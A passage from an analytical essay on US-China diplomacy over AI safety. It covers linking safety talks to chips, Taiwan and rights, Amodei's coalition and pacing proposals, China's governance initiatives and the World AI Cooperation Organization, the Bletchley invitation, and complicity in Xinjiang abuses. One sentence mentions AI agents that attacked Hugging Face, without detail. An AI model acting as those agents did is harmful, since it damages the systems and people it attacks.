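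Adding more issues can make such a deal acceptable to both sides, but this does not always benefit the democracy. A package of the accord, the rights concession and the original chip sale would leave each side with +2. Both would prefer that to no deal, but the democracy would have had +5 from the accord alone.

These are good reasons for the conservative warning that linking the issues would let Beijing trade cooperation on AI safety for concessions on Taiwan or technology. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, raises both Taiwan and technology but does not connect either to a trade over AI safety. Harding opposes any deal that would send China more of America's most advanced chips or weaken controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He accepts that the two leaders might discuss AI guardrails, but wants American officials to doubt that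 guardrails they cannot enforce or verify would restrain China.

Harding discusses Taiwan separately and wants decisions about arms sales to the island to follow its security needs and American law, not to serve as leverage in any negotiation with Beijing. Trump had said the sales could be "a very good negotiating chip", and a White House review was holding up a package worth more than $14 billion. Harding also opposes giving up unrelated security interests to free Americans detained in China. The brief is therefore closer to separation than its call to "preserve U.S. leverage" suggests, since Harding mostly wants Washington to keep its leverage rather than bargain with it.

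Trump's remark about arms sales is the best evidence of a real danger that AI safety and Taiwan will become part of the same bargain. No such bargain appears in the official accounts of the 2026 summits.

### The entente

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies change the balance of power before they bargain. Under this "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to wield military superiority as "the stick" and a share in AI's benefits as "the carrot", according to a passage quoted in the commentary *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*.

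Countries would receive those benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and accepting the bargain. According to the commentary, the same technology would then help to defeat censorship in those countries.

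The entente links issues on a very large scale, offering new medicines and economic growth in exchange for political alignment. It partly avoids the problem of empty threats, because withholding technology from outsiders would not endanger the coalition the way withholding safety warnings would. But the coalition needs a lead so large that rivals stop competing, and until it has one, the strategy gives them a strong reason to race.

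Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the entente fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, regardless of one's geopolitical preferences. He worries mainly that nobody yet knows how to control the systems both sides would be racing to build. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Bauschard thinks Amodei has not shown how a small lead in models would turn into military domination, or why factories, energy and alliances would matter so little.

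### What Amodei has asked of China since

Amodei still supports the plan's chip controls, and Anthropic has argued for them in Washington. Chhabra (2025), who led the American delegation in Geneva before he joined the company, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need not to squander it.

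In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and notes that he named AI companies as the next tier of risk.

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a more detailed version of the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, defend each other against hostile AI, and bring AI's benefits to developing countries. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit less naturally aligned countries that were willing to meet its standards.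 Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join.

This plan bundles catastrophic risk with political values, because a government has to change how it treats its citizens to get the full benefits of membership. China could still adopt the safety standards without joining. But the coalition might wait a long time if it required China to accept its terms before working with it on dangerous models, and anyone can download most of China's models in the meantime.

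By September, Amodei was instead proposing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that companies admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He gave two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. The steps did not have to happen strictly in order. In describing the step on authoritarian governments, he warned about verification but set no condition about rights.

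Amodei did not offer China any chips. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he thought such measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

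In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) restated the position as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He applauded the new incident hotline but still insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His view on catastrophic risk had thus moved close to that of the supporters of separate talks, although he never withdrew the coalition plan.

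Critics in China found the September proposal contradictory. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the state-run newspaper Global Times that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University saw the proposal as an attempt to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese rivals. Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its competitors, which is a reason to check its claims about China against other evidence. *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, called the idea a banquet laid as a trap, because China would have to either accept a framework built on American testing standards or take the blame for refusing to act responsibly.

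The contradiction matters much more for a joint slowdown than for technical exchange, which benefits China whether or not it can buy American chips. If China joined a slowdown while chip controls tightened, it would have to accept a growing disadvantage.

Washington did not support the plan either. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that European governments also said halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had not proposed a halt. Before a coalition could set terms for China, the American government would have to agree on them.

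### How long the leverage lasts

The United States can bargain from strength only while it stays ahead, and export controls may not keep it ahead for long. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the system through which Western allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's growth weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the system did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. The study finds the current controls on China similarly porous. Harding cites analysts who give the United States 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. If they are right, Washington should bargain soon, because waiting for a wider lead, as McGuire recommends, could leave it with less to offer.

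Washington has also used chips to bargain over other issues. In July 2025, the Trump administration reversed its block on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and presented the decision as leverage in its negotiations with Beijing. Rhodium Group, a research firm, read the reversal partly as an implicit admission that Chinese pressure, including the licensing of critical raw materials, had worked. If Washington trades access to chips for minerals, it can no longer offer that access in exchange for a safety agreement.

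A state that repeatedly uses its leverage also encourages the other side to avoid depending on it. Harding cites a report that China's deal to buy Boeing aircraft was "falling apart" because Beijing feared relying on support that Washington could later restrict. If Chinese leaders think the same way about chips, each threat to cut off supplies gives them more reason to make their own.

Access to chips may win more concessions from countries that have not yet chosen a side. In an analysis of what should replace the Biden administration's rules on AI chip exports, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", along with tougher action on smuggling to China. It also warns that excessive control would shut American companies out of major markets and put the US lead at risk.

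American policy on China remains unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to Beijing and firm enforcement of the chip controls, and considers a middle path more likely than either. That would make bargaining harder, because Beijing could not tell whether Washington would bargain over access to chips.

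## Beijing's case for treating safety, development and sovereignty together

The Chinese government also links AI safety to other issues, although it does not present this as a bargain. Its official texts describe a single fair order for AI, in which countries guard against disasters together, all have access to the technology, and each governs AI at home as it sees fit. Chinese officials acknowledge most of the dangers on the American list, but these texts always discuss them alongside barriers to other countries' development.

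### Safety in the official texts

Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) in October 2023 at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. A supporter of narrow safety talks would agree with much of it. It says that AI should always remain under human control, that governments should test systems according to their level of risk, and that countries should work together to keep the technology from terrorists and organised criminals.

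In the same document, Beijing claims that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its "social system". It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It does not name the United States, but the timing makes the target fairly clear. Washington had banned exports of high-end Nvidia chips to China a year earlier and extended its restrictions on chipmaking machines that same month, according to Asia Times (2026).

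The Initiative also asks companies that supply AI abroad to obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and China's laws include political censorship. This is awkward for supporters of separation, who would leave censorship out of the talks without taking a position on it. A government that endorsed the Initiative would instead be accepting that each state may decide on censorship for itself. Beijing also brings values into the text by listing democracy and freedom among the common values that AI should follow.

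Finally, China supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. It sent the text of the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General within days. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) lists it under agenda items on sustainable development, information security, biological weapons and cybercrime, which suggests the Initiative was meant to cover a wide range of issues.

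Safety comes tenth of the thirteen points in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), after innovation, infrastructure, data and energy. Its practical measures include a system for testing AI risks and arrangements for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. The next point makes the UN the "main channel" for governance. The plan is milder on trade than the Initiative. It calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" but doesn't mention coercive measures or exclusive groups.

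Safety had moved up the list by July 2026, when Xi made it the second of four points in his keynote speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Xi, 2026). He called for early-warning and emergency systems, and later for measures to "forestall loss of control". But he ended the safety point with a complaint about technology restrictions, asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others.

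In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment as Western researchers understand it. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, links the new emphasis to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. But a country that wants to lead has to show that it shares other countries' concerns.

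The conference's closing document, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), has the most detailed safety passages of the series. It warns that frontier models could threaten power, finance and transport networks, and calls for leading companies to build in guardrails, clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and global crisis mechanisms against misuse by terrorists. The points that follow cover the UN's central role, stable supply chains and respect for different social systems. Yao (2026), secretary-general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, reads all fifteen points as one framework in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*. China issued the statement as host, so it does not bind the other delegations.

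### Why safety rules can look like containment

China's argument starts from the US lead in computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The United States also restricts the chips that China would need to catch up. If the US government also leads in writing safety rules, it can choose rules that its own companies already meet, or limits that stop others from reaching the level it has reached. Safety rules could then hold China back as export controls do, while being presented as a benefit to everyone.

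Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, expected the September talks to produce a few weak clauses on risk and no American concessions on technology access. Chen thought Washington wanted global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

American officials have given this suspicion some support. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) collects Bessent's remarks from the May summit. He said the two countries could discuss AI because "we are in the lead", and that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on the models and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official who heard this could reasonably question the purpose of a shared safety standard.

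Other countries have similar worries about access. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group formed to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many members wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise. In the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Beijing's priorities are therefore popular with other governments, whatever its motives for promoting them.

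The main reply is that export controls and safety rules have different justifications. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the May summit that it would be "dumb" to sell America's best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. That reason would hold even if every Chinese model were safe. A test of whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a virus addresses a different danger, and its result does not depend on who supplied the chips. Beijing can judge a safety rule based on such a test by its content, including whether American companies must also follow it and whether Chinese engineers can repeat the test.

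This reply is convincing for testing methods and incident warnings, but much less so for a joint slowdown, which would preserve a gap that the controls helped to create. McGuire's strategy weakens the reply further because it deliberately joins the two policies that the reply keeps separate.

China's own conduct doesn't fully match its complaint about barriers. It has used licensing of critical raw materials to pressure Washington, and Arcesati noted press reports in July 2026 that China might restrict access to its open-source models.

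Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chip suggests the dispute is about more than supply. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance reports that Washington had approved sales of up to 75,000 chips each to around ten Chinese companies, but that Nvidia had delivered none by late May. Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases. The Fudan article attributes this to the American conditions. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering. Accepting those terms could also mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. If Washington can later change the terms, an offer of chips in exchange for safety commitments may therefore be worth less to Beijing than many Americans assume.

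### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has started to build an institution around its position. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Xi promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. On 16 July 2026, the day before the Shanghai conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

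The agreement's stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The organisation's planned work is mostly about development. Xinhua lists three tasks: helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role in governance. None specifically addresses catastrophic risk. Xinhua also assures members that joining will not place unnecessary limits on their own AI development or affect their cooperation with others. Given that assurance, states are unlikely to use the organisation to agree to binding safety limits.

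At the conference, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. Chinese ministries also published a plan to cooperate in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Asia Times cited Chinese media and commentators as saying that China had forged AI "partnerships" with 28 nations at the conference. These are almost certainly the WAICO signatures. *China, Russia, Brazil, 26 other countries to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (Paulinus, 2026) lists 29 signatories, including China. The other 28 became founding members of an organisation, which is different from signing separate partnerships with Beijing.

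The number is also out of date. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July, from Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the total at 38 founding members. Xinhua reported that China's legislature had approved the agreement three days earlier, and Guo said China was the first to ratify it. He said the organisation was still being set up, so "founding member" for now mostly means a country that has signed the agreement.

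WAICO is somewhat at odds with China's support for the UN. The 2023 Initiative backed discussions within the UN framework about a governing institution, but Caixin Global (2026) points out that WAICO operates outside the UN system. However, UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative.

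Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought WAICO was more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said, wrongly, that few African countries had joined; ten signed on the first day. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. She thought the offer was more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, but wanted to see a broader range of members.

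Li proposed WAICO about five months before the American group Pax Silica began, so WAICO doesn't appear to have started as a response to it, though Xiao notes that some people in Washington see WAICO as China's answer to the group. Countries can also join both, as Kazakhstan has.

### Narrower proposals from Chinese scholars

Several Chinese scholars would start with a much narrower agenda than the official package. In May 2026, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) singled out AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse as subjects for the U.S. and Chinese governments. Xiao says that Chinese and American experts have already covered both in unofficial meetings, along with loss of control and the definition of terms.

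By September Xiao had a fuller agenda, based on three categories from the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Misuse by terrorists and criminals would come first. The two governments could agree which kinds of critical infrastructure deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber operations. For malfunctions, a regular technical working group would compare tests and incident reports. The third category, systemic risks, would cover issues such as child safety and jobs, which Xiao thinks may be the least politically sensitive. Agencies could name emergency contacts first and later develop these into a crisis channel.

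Xiao's list leaves out chips, WAICO and the UN, but it isn't purely technical, because it includes coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation. Officials from the two countries would quickly disagree about which statements count as disinformation.

In the Center's article on the May summit, research assistants at Fudan also see a shared security interest in stopping terrorists and criminals from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Yet they call chips the most practical and easily verified test of "both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. They would let safety talks go ahead without a deal on chips, but would judge those talks partly by what happens to chips. Their position is closer than Xiao's to Beijing's official one, and American negotiators should probably expect to encounter it.

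### How Beijing has behaved in the talks

China's conduct in the bilateral talks only partly matches its position that safety, development and sovereignty belong together. Its delegation raised chip controls in Geneva in 2024. In May 2026 its foreign ministry spoke of promoting the "development and governance" of AI together, and the dialogue agreed in September covers benefits as well as risks. But China accepted that dialogue and an incident channel without any announced American concession on chips, and Xi still asked for closer coordination in Shenzhen despite the tighter controls of November. The channel also leaves out the UN and the developing countries for which Beijing demands an equal voice.

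This evidence has limits. Xiao observed in early September that Beijing had not published a clear agenda for the dialogue, and Chinese officials may have set conditions in private. China has also suspended talks on other subjects because of Taiwan, so its willingness to keep AI separate may not last.

Beijing probably links safety, development and sovereignty only when doing so is useful. In Shanghai, linking them wins support from governments that want computing power and training. In a closed meeting with Americans, insisting on the link would mean giving up information about American models and a warning line that China also needs. Beijing has given up very little by talking so far, but a proposal to limit computing power would probably lead Chinese officials to raise chips again.

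## The objection that taking part lends legitimacy

Beijing has given up little by joining the AI talks, and some critics think it gains a good deal. An authoritarian government can't point to a free election to justify its rule, so the respect of foreign governments matters more to it. Talks on catastrophic AI risk are a good way to earn that respect, because the government's officials are seen helping to protect humanity. They benefit as soon as they join, even if the talks never make anyone safer.

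On this view, a narrow agenda makes things worse because it excludes the subjects that would embarrass the government. Chinese officials could discuss chatbot safety without having to explain why Chinese chatbots avoid questions about Tiananmen. Other countries might then come to trust Beijing on AI in general and adopt its safety tests along with its rules on information and state authority, which supporters of separation wanted to leave out.

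### Six ways it could happen

Critics use "legitimacy" for several different effects, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

| Route | How narrow cooperation would help Beijing | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A seat beside the leading democracies marks China as a rightful rule-maker | Third countries defer to China on AI more after the meeting than before |
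| Publicity at home | State media present an invitation as foreign approval | Coverage stresses China's importance, and citizens think better of the government |
| Vocabulary | Joint texts pick up the host's phrases, such as an "equal right" to develop AI | Governments that never used the phrases start to sign them |
| Control of the forum | The host chooses the topics, guests and drafts | Awkward topics and critical organisations disappear from the programme |
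| Silence | Governments hold back criticism to keep their access | Criticism falls when talks begin and recovers if they end |
| Precedent | A narrow meeting makes a wider body look normal | Officials cite the meeting when they recruit members for the wider body |

### The Bletchley invitation

Britain's decision to invite China to the November 2023 AI Safety Summit led to an unusually open argument about this kind of cooperation. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation in September. HuffPost UK noted that the timing was awkward because news had broken the week before that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, an allegation he denied.

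A week before the summit, Liz Truss, a former Conservative prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to reconsider inviting China. Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, quote her complaint that China had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions". She also said no reasonable person expected Beijing to abide by anything agreed there. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, thought "engaging with them only makes us look weak".

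Truss mostly argued that China was untrustworthy, and Duncan Smith worried about Britain's standing more than China's, so neither quite made the argument about legitimacy. Bob Seely, another Conservative critic of Beijing, came closer when he predicted a battle between open and closed societies for "countries in the middle", such as India. Yet he called the invitation "broadly good news", because he did not want to shut China out before the conversation had started.

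Objections from abroad are harder to document. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies* mentions resistance from Japan, the United States and the European Union, but not the reasons for it. All three later signed the summit's declaration alongside China.

British ministers defended inviting China to the summit on security grounds. A written answer to an MP, UK Parliament's *China* (2023), says that the government could not keep the public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". Sunak said there could be no serious strategy without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. The AI minister, Jonathan Berry, separated safety from innovation. City A.M.'s *UK minister* quotes his assurance that the summit would cover safety and not innovations, which Britain would share only with allies. The ministers explained why Britain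 wanted China to attend, but not what China would gain by attending.

*What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, a paper from the British research centre GovAI, argues that China is more likely to adopt global frameworks if it can see itself as their co-creator. Critics object to giving China that status, so if GovAI is right, a host can't improve the chances of China adopting the frameworks without granting some of what critics oppose. The researchers behind the paper did not all favour inviting China to the summit, partly because its presence might make other governments less keen to take part.

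Sunak compromised by including China on the first day and reserving the second for "like-minded" countries. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, nevertheless attended the ministerial meeting on the second day as well. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain had not listed China among the participants, and that China was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Protocol may explain some of this, since Wu was junior to the others. But Britain appears to have tried to include China without honouring it in public, an attempt that lasted only until Wu's ministry announced his attendance the next day.

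Wu's speech on the first day closely followed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier. Reuters quotes Wu as saying that all countries, whatever their size, "have equal rights to develop and use AI". His delegation also wanted developing countries to have more say in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

China then signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), the signatories agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build a scientific understanding of them and develop policies in response. By signing, China also put its name to some of its hosts' language on values, including a statement that the protection of human rights needs attention. China did not back the second day's agreement on testing AI models, and Reuters reported that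 the ministry declined to explain why.

### What Beijing gained

Chinese state media immediately used the invitation. Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who thought the summit might lose all significance without China. After the signing, Global Times' *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* presented the declaration as a sign that a future model for handling AI risks was forming with China's participation.

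But the article on the invitation also attacked the "small circle" of like-minded countries, after reports that Sunak might keep Chinese officials out of half the summit. State media could make good use of either an invitation or a snub, so the invitation benefited them less. Both articles are in English, so they are poor evidence of how people in China took the news.

China's status as an AI power came mainly from its industry. By October 2023 its companhad launched at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, according to a brokerage that Global Times cites. American policy may since have raised that status as much as any meeting has. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the White House in September 2026 while Trump resisted curbs. Xi had been asking for human control of AI since 2023, but he looks more like the responsible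 leader beside a president who has called safety warnings a "hoax", as a Guardian preview of the visit, *AI, trade, Taiwan and climate* (2026), points out.

Beijing's vocabulary has spread mostly through bodies it leads or helps run. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, finds the language of sovereignty and equal rights to AI in statements by the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. Many of their members would probably have welcomed this language even if the Bletchley summit had never taken place. Lingua Sinica traces the WAICO agreement's "people-centered approach" to Xi's 2023 Initiative, but Western texts also call for "human-centric" AI, so the similar wording may prove little. Wang also notes that China signed neither the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is meant to protect human rights and democracy,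 nor a 2024 blueprint for military AI.

Britain decided who came to which session at Bletchley, and that control worked against China. China would have the advantage at a forum in Shanghai. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a subtler case. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on Capitol Hill where two Chinese experts who take part in Beijing's governance work spoke by video and promoted China's contributions to AI safety. Sanders controlled the forum, but the discussion of safety still gave Beijing's wider campaign an audience in Congress.

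The evidence on precedent is thin. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, Shen predicted that China could hold a more influential summit of its own, and China has since founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). But Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative before Bletchley, and WAICO attracts members by offering training and technology, so Beijing would probably have founded it anyway.

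### Silence and the talks of 2026

According to the Guardian preview, human rights were on the agenda when Barack Obama received Xi in Washington in 2015. Neither government's official statement after the Beijing summit of May 2026 mentioned them, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi recent meeting under scrutiny for silence on Uyghur human rights abuses* (2026). Before the September visit, Human Rights Watch predicted in *Responding to Xi and Trump’s Illiberal World Order* (2026) that tariffs, AI and Taiwan might come up but human rights almost certainly would not.

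The AI talks probably did not cause this silence. In February, three months before the two leaders agreed to the dialogue, Human Rights Watch (2026) described the United States as "emphatically turning its back on human rights". The Biden administration held its own AI talks with China without going silent on human rights. Two days after the Geneva meeting of May 2024, it added 26 Chinese textile companies to a list of firms whose goods it bars over forced labour in Xinjiang.

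Few human rights organisations or legislators seem to have objected to the 2026 talks on the ground that they confer legitimacy. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF 2026) comes closest. It warns that AI guardrails "cannot come at the expense of ignoring" censorship, surveillance and repression, but it asks for "clear-eyed caution" and does not oppose cooperation. It draws on *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang 2026), which attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". American officials therefore have reason to be careful when Chinese officials describe what their public wants from AI, since the journalists and lawyers who might contradict them can't speak freely.

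Bob Fu of ChinaAid, a Christian rights group, accepts negotiation but objects to silence about human rights. In *Trump-Xi Summit*, Fu (2026) recalls that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear arms cuts with Soviet leaders while raising the cases of political prisoners. Fu also points to Ezra Jin, a Beijing pastor whom China freed weeks after Trump raised his case with Xi. Jin's case shows that a president can raise rights in private when the official statements omit them, and the AI dialogue still went ahead. The timing doesn't prove that Trump's request led to the release.

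In Congress, 29 House Democrats pressed for more talks with China, and their requests in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) include shared safety standards, red lines and a crisis channel. The announcement acknowledges that the two countries disagree about much but does not mention human rights. One signatory, James McGovern, has chaired the congressional commission that monitors human rights in China, so he, at least, does not seem to regard narrow talks as an endorsement. Senator Blumenthal is sceptical of the talks for reasons other than legitimacy.

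### How far the replies go

Supporters of talks can reply that China already has all the recognition it needs. It holds a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, it has had full diplomatic relations with the United States since 1979, and Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. A working group on testing methods would hardly add to that. The argument is persuasive about China's standing as a state, but less so about its standing as an authority on AI, which other governments still dispute. The argument is also much weaker for Russia, as Putin's gains in Shenzhen suggest.

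Supporters also argue that democracies that stay away let others shape the outcome. Singer later called Britain's invitation to China politically challenging but correct, because the world needed China to take part. The argument is stronger for wider forums, where third countries decide whose rules to follow. Wang notes that the United States and China both declined to join a declaration on military AI produced by a 2026 summit in Spain. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observes that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI as the bilateral dialogue began. If Washington talks to Beijing but ignores the wider forums, its absence may help China's model more than the talks do.

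A bilateral technical channel should lend less legitimacy than a multilateral body. It has no audience of undecided countries, it doesn't have to produce a joint statement of principles, and neither side hosts it permanently. Xinhua gave the New York session only one sentence. Yet even an agreement to talk has some publicity value. People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) cited the leaders' agreement on a dialogue when it accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry. Talks between the two powers alone may also flatter Beijing by treating it as Washington's only equal. Governments could limit both effects by sending specialists, avoiding ceremony and publishing their own accounts.

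### Pursuing values elsewhere

Separating AI risk talks from wider governance protects political values only if someone pursues those values elsewhere. If a government leaves the subject of censorship out of the talks and never raises it anywhere else, the result is the silence critics fear, even if the talks did not cause it. Kimmel would pursue these values through American domestic policy and the promotion of American AI abroad, but promoting American products will not necessarily protect anyone's rights.

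Much of the contest over values now takes place in the market for models, which safety talks barely touch. Wang cites a Chinese newspaper's estimate that Chinese models accounted for more than half of the world's AI use in February 2026, measured in tokens, the units of text that models process. Products built on these models can inherit their censorship. A chatbot in Uganda built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Agreeing with Beijing on how to test for bioweapon risks would not address this problem, but a democracy could still test the same models for censorship and publish the results.

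Human Rights Watch wants a coalition of rights-respecting democracies to take up the wider work without the United States. It thinks such a group could be a powerful political force and a substantial economic bloc, but admits that fear of antagonising Washington and Beijing holds many governments back.

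## The objection from complicity in rights abuses

A second objection is that democratic officials do wrong by helping a government that runs detention camps, regardless of who gains prestige from it. This is an objection about complicity, or moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Publishing censorship tests of Chinese chatbots might reduce the risk that AI talks lend Beijing legitimacy, but it would not resolve this objection.

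Cooperation can make people complicit in a government's abuses even if it gives that government no legitimacy. If American engineers secretly showed Chinese police how to search private messages faster, the Chinese government would gain no standing abroad, but the engineers would share responsibility for the arrests that followed. Some philosophers would blame them even if the police would have arrested the same people without their help. On that view, cooperation can be wrong even when it makes the other government no stronger.

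### The abuses at issue

The argument about China mostly concerns Xinjiang, the north-western region home to the Uyghurs and other largely Muslim peoples. Human Rights Watch (2019) cites credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million people in "political education" camps. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), judged that the camp system amounted to large-scale arbitrary detention and found credible signs that officials had used coercion to enforce birth control. Xinjiang's birth rate fell by almost half between 2017 and 2019.

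The Chinese government calls the camps vocational training centres and attributes the lower birth rate to urbanisation and modernisation. The UN assessment concluded that the abuses "may constitute international crimes, including crimes against humanity", as quoted in *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, an explainer by ISHR, a human rights group in Geneva.

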